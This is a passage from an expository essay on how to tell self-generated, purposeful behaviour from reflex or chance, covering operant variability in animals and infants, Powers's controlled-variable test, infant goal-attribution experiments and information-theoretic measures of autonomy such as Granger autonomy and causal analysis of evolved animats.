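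People rated the strict matcher as most like a voluntary human player. They gave a lower rating to a dot that matched its choices to its winnings equally well but followed a fixed pattern, such as five choices of one gamble, two of the next and one of the last. But when the researchers hid the winnings, people gave the highest ratings to the dots that spread their choices most evenly. So observers seem to judge by unpredictability when they can't tell whether behaviour serves a purpose.

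Neuringer and Jensen acknowledge that this is limited evidence about volition, since people may agree about what volition looks like even if it doesn't exist, just as they may agree about what Santa Claus looks like. The dots were also simple programs, so the experiment shows that a program can look voluntary to people who watch only its choices and winnings.

### Flies that turn away from heat

The fly in the white cylinder can also be tested this way. In 1991 Wolf and Heisenberg connected the torque meter to a heat source, so that the heat came on when the fly tried to turn one way, say right, and went off when it tried to turn left. The fly saw the same thing whichever way it tried to turn. The flies learned to turn mostly in the direction that kept the heat off, and they continued to do so for some time after the experimenters had switched off the heat for good.

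The period without heat matters most because no present stimulus can then explain the fly's preference for the safe side. While the heat is in use, the fly might stay on that side because each burst triggers a reflex turn away. Spontaneous turning also helps, because a fly that never tried both directions could not find out which one stopped the heat.

A fly whose attempted turns spread evenly over 16 equal bins has 4 bits of entropy. If the consequences confine it to eight of them, it has 3 bits, though it still varies within those eight. But almost any learned preference lowers entropy, including a rat's preference for the lever that brings food. The fly experiment therefore shows that consequences can narrow the range of a fly's spontaneous behaviour, but not that they can make the fly more unpredictable, as the lag rule does with pigeons. One could test that by heating the fly whenever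 a turn repeated one of its last few, while a yoked fly received the same heat whatever it did.

Variability can change usefully without learning. Neuringer and Jensen point out that *E. coli* swims fairly straight when the concentration of an attractant is rising and tumbles more when it isn't. Its variability is controlled in the broad sense, because it changes with circumstances, but the change is a species-typical response to the chemicals present at the time. Neuringer and Jensen call this elicited variability. If a bacterium could learn to tumble less because tumbling no longer brought a benefit, they would call its variability operant.

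### Infants and the mobile

For infants, the effect of a movement can itself be the reward. In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn and David Rovee tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking made it move. Babies about ten weeks old soon kicked much more often. Other babies, who saw an experimenter move the mobile regardless of what they did, showed no such increase. Much like the yoked control, this comparison separates the effect of seeing the mobile move from the effect of making it move.

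Scott Kelso, Aliza Sloan and Nancy Jones returned to this arrangement in a 2023 study. They used motion capture to record the movements of both the mobile and babies three to four months old. In some babies, the rate of kicking rose abruptly after the researchers connected a foot to the mobile, which they interpret as the moment the baby discovered that it could move the mobile. They also argue that the pauses matter as much as the kicks, because a baby that stops and sees the mobile stop learns something it could not have learned by kicking more.

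Mutual information makes this argument precise, because the information shared by the kicks and the mobile's movements can't exceed the entropy of the kicks. Suppose the mobile moves in exactly those seconds when the baby kicks, and each second is independent of the last. If the baby kicks in half of the seconds, the kicks and movements share 1 bit per second. If it kicks in nine out of ten, they share 0.47 bits per second. If it kicks in every second, they share none, and the baby sees the same thing as if the mobile were moving by itself.

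Babies may pause for reasons other than testing whether their kicks move the mobile. They tire, and they often lie still while looking at something interesting, so the mobile's movement might cause the pauses directly. If they pause to test the connection, they should alternate more between kicking and stillness when kicking moves the mobile only some of the time, and less once they have had enough experience with a reliable connection. A yoked group, who saw the same movements of the mobile without controlling them, would show how much of the stillness came from watching.

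## Testing whether varied movements serve one end

A pigeon can use unpredictable pecking to earn food, but behaviour can also serve an end without being unpredictable. An alternative mark of agency is therefore equifinality, which means that a system reaches the same end while its movements vary with conditions.

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James compares Romeo heading for Juliet with iron filings heading for a magnet. They can't be told apart while the way is clear, because both move in a straight line. A card in the way stops the filings, since their path is fixed. Romeo can take another route when blocked because only his end is fixed, and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

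The difference appears only when something gets in the way, so an observer has to supply obstacles or wait for them. Reaching the same end by different paths is also not enough. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would say it is trying to get there.

The four devices rank in nearly the opposite order for equifinality as for unpredictability. The reflex device turns left for one light and right for the other, and always ends up turned towards the light. The noisy reflex device ends up turned towards it nine times in ten. The dice device, which had the highest entropy rate, and the counter do so only by chance.

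### Disturbing the result

The American control theorist William Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots Part 4*, argues that an organism's behaviour is not its motor output. It is some consequence of that output, which acts together with unpredictable disturbances. In a world full of disturbances, the same consequence can recur only if the output varies to make up for them. An observer who wants to know what an animal is doing should therefore look for something that stays steadier than it ought to. Powers's procedure, the test for the controlled variable, goes roughly like this:

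1. Guess what the system is keeping steady.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change this variable if the system did nothing to oppose it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, the guess was wrong.
4. If it changes much less, check that the system's own actions are what oppose the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and see whether the opposition stops.

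Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end, and a volunteer, who has privately decided to keep the knot above a dot on the table, holds the other. When the experimenter moves their end 10 centimetres to the left, the volunteer moves theirs 10 centimetres to the right, and the knot hardly moves. If the bands are alike and the volunteer keeps still, the knot should move about 5 centimetres to the left.

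The last step of the test matters because the volunteer might be watching the experimenter's hand and moving the same distance the other way. Hiding the knot with a card would show whether the volunteer is doing that or controlling the knot's position. CSGnet's *Tutorial PCT*, a collection of discussions about Powers's theory, explains that if the opposition continues when the person can no longer see the variable, the observer has misidentified it and must look further. If the opposition stops, the observer has found both the variable and its reference level, the state towards which the person's actions tend to restore it. In this test, the reference level is the knot above the dot.

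The marble fails the test because it does nothing to oppose a push. If someone pushes it up the side of the bowl, it moves as far as we would predict from its weight and the slope.

More than one controlled variable can fit the same result. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target beside it might be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the slope of the line between them. Both are zero when the cursor is level. An experimenter can test which one the person is controlling by moving the cursor and target further apart sideways, so that the same vertical distance makes a gentler slope. A person controlling the slope should then tolerate larger vertical errors.

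### A person who mirrors a disturbance

Suppose a person uses a joystick to hold a cursor in the middle of a screen while a computer pushes it about. The cursor's position *c* is the joystick's contribution *o* plus the disturbance *d*. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each of them varies. The variance of a sum is

Var(*c*) = Var(*o*) + Var(*d*) + 2 Cov(*o*,*d*)

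The last term, the covariance, is zero if the joystick and the disturbance are independent, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Let *o* and *d* each have a variance of 100. The cursor would have a variance of 200 if they were independent, and 100 if the person had left the joystick alone. A measured variance of 4 is far below both figures, so the person must be opposing the disturbance.

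The formula also gives a covariance of (4 − 200)/2 = −98 between the joystick and the disturbance. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 10 each, gives a correlation of −0.98, so an observer who knew the disturbance could account for about 96% of the variance in the joystick's movements. The person is plainly acting for a purpose, but their movements fail the test of being more variable than the stimuli, because they have the same variance as the disturbance and little residual variability. Someone with perfect control would have no residual variability, like the reflex device.

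This result depends on counting the disturbance as the stimulus, although the person sees only the cursor. If the cursor is counted as the stimulus, the person passes easily. The joystick's variance is 100 and the cursor's is 4, so the joystick varies 25 times as much as what the person sees. Their covariance is 100 − 98 = 2 and their standard deviations are 10 and 2, so their correlation is 0.1, and the cursor's present position accounts for 1% of the variance in the joystick's movements.

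According to an article in The Psychologist, Powers's theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between input and output when a person holds an input steady. Powers published tracking experiments of this kind in 1978. Psychologists who look for the stimulus that causes each response would find almost nothing in such experiments, even though the person is responding to the cursor all the time.

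The other 99% need not be self-generated. A very simple controller can add up the cursor's past errors and move the joystick against the total. Its movements would be hard to predict from the present error alone, but could be predicted exactly from the whole history of errors. The cursor is also an unusual stimulus, because the person's own movements help determine where it goes.

Another weakness of comparing variances is that the result depends on the joystick's sensitivity. If the experimenter halves the sensitivity, the person has to move the joystick twice as far to have the same effect on the cursor, and the variance of the movements rises from 100 to about 400. This change of setting alone makes the person's movements vary more than the disturbance.

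Changing the setting can distinguish control from a fixed response to the disturbance. After the change, a device that always moved the joystick a set distance for a given disturbance would cancel only half of it. A person soon moves the joystick further and brings the cursor back to the middle. Heisenberg and Wolf's flies did something harder when they learned to steer even though their turns moved the scene in the opposite direction from normal.

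### The thermostat

An ordinary thermostat passes Powers's test. If someone opens a window, the room cools less than it would with the heating off. Warming the sensor by hand stops the thermostat from opposing the cold. Over a winter, the heating's output closely follows the heat the house loses, just as the joystick followed the disturbance. Passing the test therefore shows that a system controls something, but it shows agency only if thermostats are agents.

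According to WordDisk's *William T. Powers*, supporters of Powers's theory answer that somebody outside the thermostat sets its target temperature, whereas a living system generates its own targets, usually because a higher-level control system needs them. This difference may well be important, but the test can't detect it, because it reveals only a system's reference level, not where that level came from.

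The test also works best when the end is fixed. Someone deliberately drawing circles with the cursor will seem to have no control over its distance from the middle until the observer considers a moving target. The fly in the white cylinder is a harder case, because nobody has identified what it may have been keeping steady by turning, and an observer can't disturb a variable without first guessing what it is. The equifinality test is therefore much easier to apply to goal-directed behaviour than to the exploratory behaviour that interested Heisenberg.

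### Which disc is alive?

The two marks can pick out different individuals in the same scene. In *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) discuss an experiment in which one disc on a screen changed speed and direction unpredictably while another followed it persistently. If unpredictable, self-generated movement is the mark of an animate thing, the fleeing disc is animate and its pursuer could be a heat-seeking device, whereas the pursuer is animate if the mark is adjusting to an end. Young infants could tell the chase from the same movements made independently, but this doesn't show which disc, if either, they took to be alive.

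Other experiments have tried to find out which cues infants rely on to identify agents. The objects were props that the experimenters moved or shapes that a computer drew. None was an agent, so the results show only what observers take to be an agent.

The best-known early proposal came from the American psychologist David Premack in 1990. According to Guajardo and Woodward's *Is Agency Skin Deep?* (2004), he proposed that self-propulsion alone leads infants to see something as a goal-directed agent. Infants do notice self-propulsion. The 2023 review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies only days old prefer to look at shapes that move by themselves or change speed.

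An observer can notice self-generated movement without seeing an intention in it. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, found that infants of 5 to 6.5 months were surprised when a box they had seen to be inert reversed direction by itself, but not when a self-propelled box did. Their reactions could reflect an expectation about energy, without any thought of goals.

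To test whether infants see an object as having a goal, researchers usually measure how long they look, because infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005), 5-month-olds first saw a box move back and forth on its own. The experimenters then added two objects, and the box repeatedly approached one. When it later approached the other, the infants looked longer, as if they had expected it to keep its preference. The effect disappeared when the box had a long handle that stuck through the side wall, so that someone out of sight might have been moving it.

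The handle removed evidence both that the box supplied its own energy and that it controlled where it went, so the result supports Premack less clearly than it seems to. In *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) favour control. They think the infants saw the box as an agent because it changed its behaviour when the objects appeared. In work by Susan Johnson and colleagues, 12-month-olds saw an oval object covered in green fibre that only approached the same object repeatedly, and they formed no expectation about which object it would approach next. Self-propulsion and a fixed, repeated action were not enough, and Baillargeon and colleagues point out that a ceiling fan has both.

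According to *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, several other studies also found that simple self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to see a goal. These findings attracted little attention because most came from control conditions, which were not the studies' main interest.

### Different routes to the same place

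The most direct evidence that infants use variation comes from a task in which they watch an object go around an obstacle many times to reach a target. The experimenters then remove the obstacle. If the infants think the object wants to reach the target, they should expect it to go straight there, and look longer if it takes the old detour.

In 2005 a Japanese team led by Kazunori Kamewari found this pattern in 6.5-month-olds who watched a person or a humanoid robot, but not in those who watched a box. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra suspected that the box's movements had been too repetitive. When he varied whether the box went round the obstacle on the left or the right, infants expected it to take the direct path once the obstacle was gone. He concluded that variability of behaviour is the "single most important behavioural cue" for identifying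 a goal-directed agent.

Csibra's box varied its route very little, by at most 1 bit per trip. Both routes were efficient and led to the same place, so the study doesn't show that infants would see a goal in a box that wandered. The variation also differed somewhat from Romeo's, because Romeo changes his path in response to the wall, while the obstacle here stayed the same and nothing required the box to change sides. The infants may have taken this unforced variation as a sign that the box was choosing its route.

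Biro and colleagues tested the other kind of variation, in which the path changes because the obstacle does. They also removed any sign of self-propulsion. They showed 42 infants, about 12 months old, one circle hitting a second, which immediately flew in an arc over a column and landed beside a third. The height of the column varied between trials, and the arc always just cleared it. When the column was gone, the infants looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path. They apparently attributed a goal to the circle even though it had moved only after being hit. The effect was statistically modest (*p* < 0.05), but an earlier experiment with circles that flew in from off the screen had given the same result in 9- and 12-month-olds.

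Self-propulsion still helped when the behaviour was ambiguous. In a second experiment, with 83 infants, the circle always took a straight path, so it showed no sign of adjustment. For half of the infants it moved as soon as another circle touched it, and for the other half it moved half a second after the touch, as though by itself. Later, only the infants who had seen the delay looked longer when the circle hopped over nothing than when it jumped over an obstacle or bumped into one.

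But the infants did not distinguish between jumping and bumping, which is strange if they thought the circle was heading for the target. Biro and colleagues suggest that the infants also considered another goal: the circle might be getting away from the other circle, which had touched it. They support this with a strong correlation (*r* = 0.825) between two scores: how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump, and how much longer at the hop than at the bump. If each infant had settled on one goal, those who looked longer at the jump should have looked less at the bump. But both scores include the looking time for the hop, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

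Infants consider more than movement. Guajardo and Woodward showed 7- and 12-month-olds a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys. When the hand was bare, the infants looked longer if it later grasped the other toy. When the hand was covered by a metallic gold glove, they did not look longer, although it made the same movements.

### Too regular and too random

Johnson's green object also provides a test of self-generated variability that serves no visible end. 12-month-olds treated the object as an agent after it answered an experimenter's speech with varying beeps, but not after it made varying beeps while the experimenter stayed silent. Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that infants do not take variable self-generated behaviour as evidence of agency if it appears random. They also cite preliminary evidence that infants accept a motionless object as an agent if it beeps when one particular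 object comes into view but not when another does.

In *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, Tauzin and Gergely (2021) showed infants an animation in which two unfamiliar objects took turns producing three sounds. They varied how well one object's sounds predicted the other's. The reply to A-B-C was always identical in one condition, partly different in another (such as A-D-E), and random in a third. One of the objects then turned towards one of two things beside it, and the researchers measured whether the infants looked where it had turned, as infants do when they take the turning object for an agent.

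The scores below are proportions of looking time, adjusted for where the infants looked beforehand and put on a logarithmic scale.

| Replies | Looking at the indicated object | Looking at the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Partly different | 0.060 | −0.009 |
| Random | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Only the infants who had heard partly different replies looked reliably more at the indicated object. Timing can't explain this, since the objects took turns in all three conditions. An earlier study by the same researchers found no such effect when a single object produced variable sounds alone.

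Tauzin and Gergely explain the result with the example of a predator. If it copied its prey's every movement, the distance between them would never shrink, and if it moved at random, it would catch the prey only by luck. They infer that social goals require behaviour that is partly predictable. The argument works against copying, but not against predictability in general. A predator that always ran straight towards its prey would be perfectly predictable from the prey's position, and would still catch the prey if it were faster. The person with the joystick likewise succeeds by matching the disturbance as closely as possible in the opposite direction.

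In this experiment, infants responded when one object's signal partly, but not fully, predicted the other's reply. The light also partly predicts the noisy reflex device's turns, but the prediction is incomplete only because the device's steering is faulty.

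## Measuring how far an action is caused from within

When stimuli don't explain a system's behaviour, the system isn't necessarily the source of it. The dice device has 2 bits of residual variability per move, but nothing about the device at one moment helps determine what it does next. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that also take into account the system's past or its internal mechanism.

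### What the system's own past adds

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, start from two requirements. The environment must not fix the system's next state, and the system's own present state must help to fix it. Their measure is the information that the last state adds about the next one, for an observer who already knows the history of the environment:

*A* = *H*(*X*ₜ|*E*) − *H*(*X*ₜ|*X*ₜ₋₁,*E*)

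Here *X*ₜ is the system's state at step *t*, *X*ₜ₋₁ its state one step earlier, and *E* the history of the environment over a chosen number of steps. *A* is zero if the environment determines *X*ₜ, because both terms are then zero. It is also zero if *X*ₜ₋₁ does not help predict *X*ₜ, because the two terms are then equal.

The table gives the scores of the four devices in bits. The state is the last move, and the environment is the lights up to the present one.

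| Device | Uncertainty given the lights | Uncertainty given the lights and the last move | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy reflex | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Dice | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Counter | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The measure handles faulty steering and dice well, but it gives the counter the highest score possible for a device with four moves. A device with a longer cycle would score even higher. The second hand of a clock, which moves in 60 steps, would score log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. A clock with three hands takes 43,200 positions in twelve hours and would score 15.4 bits.

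This is the main objection to using the measure as a test of agency. It is a weaker objection to using the measure for self-determination, because the counter's own position does determine what it does next. Bertschinger's 2009 summary of the work reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the counter only stores its place in a cycle.

The contents of a system's memory may also have come from outside. The device that displays the last two lights scores 1 bit if the observer considers only the present light, because the previous display shows what the previous light was. If the observer considers both lights, the score is zero. In a system whose starting state eventually stops mattering, a long enough history of the environment accounts for all of the system's behaviour except what is due to chance. The counter is an exception because its starting position always matters.

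A system driven by chance can also score highly if it remembers the outcome. Suppose a device picks its move by throwing a four-sided die on one step in ten, chosen at random, and otherwise repeats its last move. Its next move matches its last one 92.5% of the time, which leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty out of 2, so it scores about 1.5 bits even though all the variety in its behaviour comes from the die.

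The score also depends on what the observer counts as the state. If the dice device takes its moves from a pseudo-random number generator, an observer who sees only the moves will give it a score of 0. An observer who can read the generator's memory will find that it fully determines the next move, and will score that move at 2 bits.

### When the system acts on its surroundings

The four devices have no effect on the light, but animals constantly change what they sense. Suppose the counter has four lamps and switches on a different one with each kind of move. An observer who knows which lamp is on can then predict the next move without knowing the last one, so the score drops from 2 bits to 0 even though the counter is as autonomous as before.

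When a system has full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using the mutual information between the system's successive states. This restores the counter's 2 bits. When influence runs in both directions, neither formula distinguishes correlations produced by the system from those produced by the environment. For such cases, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version, which requires knowledge of how the parts affect each other. An experimenter could get some of this knowledge by lighting the lamps in random order. If the counter kept to its usual cycle, this would show that the lamps are an effect of its moves and not a cause.

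Even the causal version has trouble when the system and its environment jointly determine an action. Suppose a device repeats its last move when a light comes on at the left and switches to its other move when the light comes on at the right. Neither the light nor the last move alone helps predict the next move, but together they determine it. The original formula gives this device a score of 1 bit, while the mutual information between its successive moves is 0. It seems wrong to attribute the move wholly to either the device or its environment. Many ordinary actions are like this. For example, what an animal does about food depends on both the food and its hunger.

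Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a computer model called the Game of Life. A glider consists of different cells from one moment to the next, so someone has to decide what counts as the same system before calculating anything. The termite-gut organism that bacteria propel raised a similar problem for the energy check.

### Granger autonomy

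Many records of behaviour are continuous measurements, such as a fly's torque, and sorting these into a few categories discards information. *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) adapts Granger causality, a method from econometrics in which one series "causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other. A system has Granger autonomy, or G-autonomy, if adding its own past to the past of outside variables improves forecasts of its future.

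To calculate it, one fits two linear forecasts. The first uses only the past of the outside variables, and the second also uses the system's own past. If ε is the error of the first forecast and ε′ the error of the second, then

G-autonomy = ln [Var(ε) / Var(ε′)]

Suppose an animal's turning speed at each step is 0.8 times its last speed plus a random amount with a variance of 1, and nothing outside the animal affects it. The variance of its speed is then 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.78. Outside variables don't help predict the speed, so a prediction based on them alone has an error variance of 2.78. Adding the animal's own past speeds reduces the error variance to 1, so its G-autonomy is ln(2.78/1), or 1.02.

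Linear forecasts are enough when all the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the many-variable form of the bell curve). *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) shows that linear regression then captures all the dependence between the variables, and Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding information measure. By the same reasoning, a G-autonomy of 1.02 is equivalent to about 0.74 bits on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure.

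Outside the Gaussian case, the linear assumption can hide self-determination completely. In the most chaotic form of the logistic map, each value *x* leads to 4*x*(1 − *x*), so every value fixes the next. But successive values have no linear correlation, so the system's G-autonomy is zero. For the counter, G-autonomy depends on how many past moves the forecast uses. If we number its moves 1 to 4, a linear forecast from the last move alone gives a G-autonomy of only 0.04. Any four successive moves add up to 10, so a linear forecast from the last three makes no errors, and the G-autonomy is infinite.

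Recording more often also raises the score. If someone measured the same turning animal twice per step, each speed would be about 0.89 times the one before it plus a smaller random amount. G-autonomy would rise from 1.02 to 1.61, although the animal hadn't changed. Anything that changes slowly, such as the temperature of a large pond, will score highly for the same reason. A slow drift, such as a fly's fatigue, can also raise the score because the recent past then helps to predict the near future. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems recorded at the same rate and under steady conditions.

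The result also depends on the choice of outside variables. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a second element duplicates an autonomous one, the first no longer appears autonomous, because the duplicate predicts it just as well. An animal's left leg might lose its autonomy if a researcher listed the right leg among the outside variables. They solve this by treating such elements as one group. The formula then replaces each variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the errors spread.

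*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a computer model of predation. One would expect this if autonomy is useful to agents. But an agent that had only evolved smoother movements would also score higher, so the increase needn't mean that its decisions had become more independent.

### Tracing a single action to its causes

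Both measures so far average over many steps, so they cannot identify what caused a particular action. A researcher who knows the complete mechanism can identify the cause by calculating what would have happened from any other state. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) did this in *When is an action caused from within?* for simulated agents, or "animats", with tiny evolved brains.

Each animat sits at the bottom of a grid 35 units wide and 16 high, and moves left or right to catch or avoid blocks that drift sideways as they fall. Its brain has up to eight nodes that are either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. A sensor is on when a block is directly above it. A single reading doesn't show which way the block is drifting, so every animat needs some memory.

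The researchers compared three conditions. In the baseline, animats with two sensors had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3. In the second, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, the hard task, they had two sensors again but had to catch blocks of widths 1 and 4 and avoid those of widths 2 and 3. In each condition, 50 populations of 100 animats evolved separately for 30,000 generations.

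For each motor state, the researchers looked for its actual cause among the states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier. They defined the actual cause as the earlier state about which the motor state gives the most information that can't be divided into separate parts. They measured the cause's strength in bits, where 1 bit means roughly that the motor state makes the earlier state twice as probable as it would be if the link between them were cut.

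At one step in one animat's life, the state of a sensor and a hidden node caused the first motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden nodes caused the second motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and the combined state of the two motors added another 0.415 bits. The animat's other sensor was connected to both motors but played no part in this action, though it did in a later one, a difference that a wiring diagram would not have shown.

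Juel and colleagues measured how much of the cause was internal by dividing each strength equally among the nodes involved. In the example, the hidden nodes account for half of the 1.415-bit strength and two-thirds of each of the two 0.415-bit strengths, for a total of 1.26 out of 2.245 bits, or 56%.

They then looked for the causes of these causes, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors remained. They had expected hidden nodes to contribute more in animats from the more demanding conditions. Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations produced animats with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 49 in the baseline condition and 48 in the hard task. The main comparison therefore used only those 11.

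The results partly supported the expectation. In both demanding conditions, the causal chains were stronger and lasted longer than in the baseline condition, and hidden nodes contributed more in absolute terms. But the share of causes that were internal was larger only in the one-sensor animats. In the hard task, sensors and hidden nodes both contributed more, so the share stayed about the same.

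Some of the increase in the one-sensor animats may come from how the researchers divided the causes. Hidden nodes make up four of the six possible sources in a two-sensor brain and four of the five in a one-sensor brain. If every source were equally likely to take part, the internal share would rise from 67% to 80% without any change in how the animats decided. The longer chains are better evidence that the one-sensor animats relied more on memory.

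How far back to trace an action's causes is also debatable. These brains follow fixed rules without randomness, so a hidden node's state results from earlier sensor readings and the brain's starting state. An action with largely internal causes one step back may have largely external causes twenty steps back. The researchers acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether the causes of a cause are themselves causes of its effect. Their analysis is best understood as measuring how long outside influences stay and interact inside the animat before it acts.

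### Agents that behave alike

If these measures all captured the same thing, they should rank agents in roughly the same order. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) tested this with 150 agents that evolved to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In one condition, each symbol kept the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent had to work them out and remember them. The comparison covered the 97 agents that completed every path.

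When the environment was defined as the last four sensor readings, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure was close to 0 for the agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the others. The extra bit was probably the memory of which symbol meant which turn. Scores hardly differed between agents in the same condition, even though their brains were wired differently. In this experiment, at least, the measure reflected what the task required rather than how each agent met it.

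Since the agents were deterministic, the second term of the formula was zero, and their autonomy scores were the variability that remained in their internal and motor states given the recent sensor readings. Conditioning on a longer record of readings might have reduced the scores to zero, but Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. This seems right, since a driver who brakes because of a lesson years ago is still the one braking.

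For the causal version, Albantakis calculated what each brain would do from every possible state, including states it never entered during the task. The scores now varied considerably within each condition, and their correlation with the original scores was 0.70.

Albantakis also measured how much the hidden nodes contributed to the direct causes of each action, using a method from game theory that credits each node with its average contribution instead of an equal share. The hidden nodes' contribution did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Another measure, integrated information, captures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. It is zero if signals between a brain's nodes travel only forwards, however well the agent performs.

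One agent, for example, had strong internal causes for its actions but a low score for determining its own states and no integrated information. Albantakis concludes that autonomy has several aspects, and that two systems that behave identically may differ widely in autonomy. People who think agency depends on what a system can do will probably see such results as a reason to doubt the measures. But differences in the mechanism must matter if the question is what caused an action.

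### Conditions that clockwork fails

Knowing the mechanism doesn't dispose of the counter. Each of its moves has an internal cause and no external one, so its internal share would be 100%. To exclude it, one needs a requirement about the kind of process inside the system. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* lists five conditions for agency:

1. There is a definite entity to which agency might belong.
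2. That entity has viable alternative actions.
3. It is free to take at least two of them.
4. A non-random process inside it generates its "will".
5. In similar circumstances it may act otherwise, if its internal process generates a different will.

The dice device fails the fourth condition. Farnsworth, who proposed the list, argues that we can't properly attribute an action to an agent if a random event inside the agent caused it. Applied strictly, this would mean that the slow, chance-driven drift in an *E. coli* cell's swimming is not the cell's own doing, though its steering towards food could still be.

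The counter seems to fail the second and third conditions, because only one move is possible at each point in its cycle. It fails the fifth only if its position in the cycle doesn't count as a will, because its moves under the same light vary with that position. If the conditions took exact internal state as given, they would also exclude a deterministic animal, which has only one possible next action in any given state.

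Farnsworth's broader requirements better separate animals from clocks. An agent must contain a goal and have organisational closure, meaning that interactions among its parts produce and maintain its form. A whirlpool has organisational closure but no goal, while the counter has neither. Farnsworth suggests that integrated information might measure how unified such a system is, though he calls the standard calculation cumbersome and limited. None of this gives a score for a particular action, and someone still has to judge what the system's goal is.

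Kagan and colleagues exclude the counter in another way, by requiring that a system's rules change with its own past activity. They argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is an agent, because circumstances may hide a capacity and different mechanisms may produce the same performance. The best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, for example. If *I* is the input, *R* the response, *T* the rule that turns one into the other and ε noise, then their highest class of system follows

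*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) + εₜ  and  *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Under the second equation, the response at one step helps determine the rule at the next. None of the four devices satisfies it. Kagan and colleagues offer it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency, which is wise, because their own example of a system that satisfies it is a simulated memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it.

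They detect the change by driving a system with a regular wave and plotting its output against its input. An ordinary memristor keeps tracing the same loop, which indicates memory with a fixed rule, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts. But their formula for the lowest class of system allows the system's sensitivity to drift for outside reasons, so a shifting loop doesn't by itself show that a system has changed its own rule. An animal that was getting tired might also produce a shifting loop.

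Whether a system's rule or only its state is changing also depends partly on how one describes the system. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity follows a fixed equation, as an ordinary memristor's resistance does, but changes more slowly, so both the sensitivity and the resistance could be called states. The classification of thermostats has a similar problem. Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in their lowest class and the "bang bang" thermostat in the middle one, although a bang-bang controller is also one that switches fully on or off.

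### What a researcher needs to know

The measures that say most about causes need information that nobody has for a whole animal.

| Measure | What it requires | Use on a living animal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from the system's own past | Many observations of states and surroundings, sorted into categories | Possible with few categories |
| Granger autonomy | Long numerical records made under steady conditions | Practical |
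| Causal version of autonomy | The system's response from every possible state | Not for a whole animal |
| Internal share of an action's causes | The complete mechanism and its state at each step | Not for a whole animal |
| Whether the rule changes | Control of the input and a record of responses over time | Practical |

An animat with eight nodes has 256 possible states, so a computer can check them all. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the network would have more than 10⁹⁰ possible states.

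The autonomy score needs only observations, but short records distort it, as they do residual variability. With 1,000 steps of the dice device sorted by the last ten lights, simple counting would give an autonomy of about 0.4 bits, when the true value is zero.

G-autonomy is easier to estimate. For the fly in the white cylinder, the score would depend only on how well its torque could be predicted from its own past values. Each turn has a standard shape, which would raise the score even if the turns began at random. Analysing the intervals between turns would avoid this problem, but the linear forecasts might miss any nonlinear order in the intervals.

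It is easier to establish whether an animal's rule for responding to a stimulus changes. After Heisenberg and Wolf's flies had learned to steer in reverse, they responded differently to the same movement of the stripe, and their own earlier turns had helped cause the change.

Researchers can also intervene on part of a mechanism without knowing all of it, as in the experiment that silenced neurons in the ellipsoid body of walking flies. Such an intervention doesn't show how much of any single movement was caused from within. That would require knowing what else reached the neurons and what they would have done without it.

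## Self-initiated action in human experiments

Unlike flies, people can be told to act without waiting for a signal, so human studies use instructions to produce self-initiated action and compare it with triggered action. In free-timing tasks, participants press a button whenever they like in one condition and as soon as they hear a tone in the other. In free-choice tasks, they choose between left and right themselves in one condition and follow an arrow in the other.

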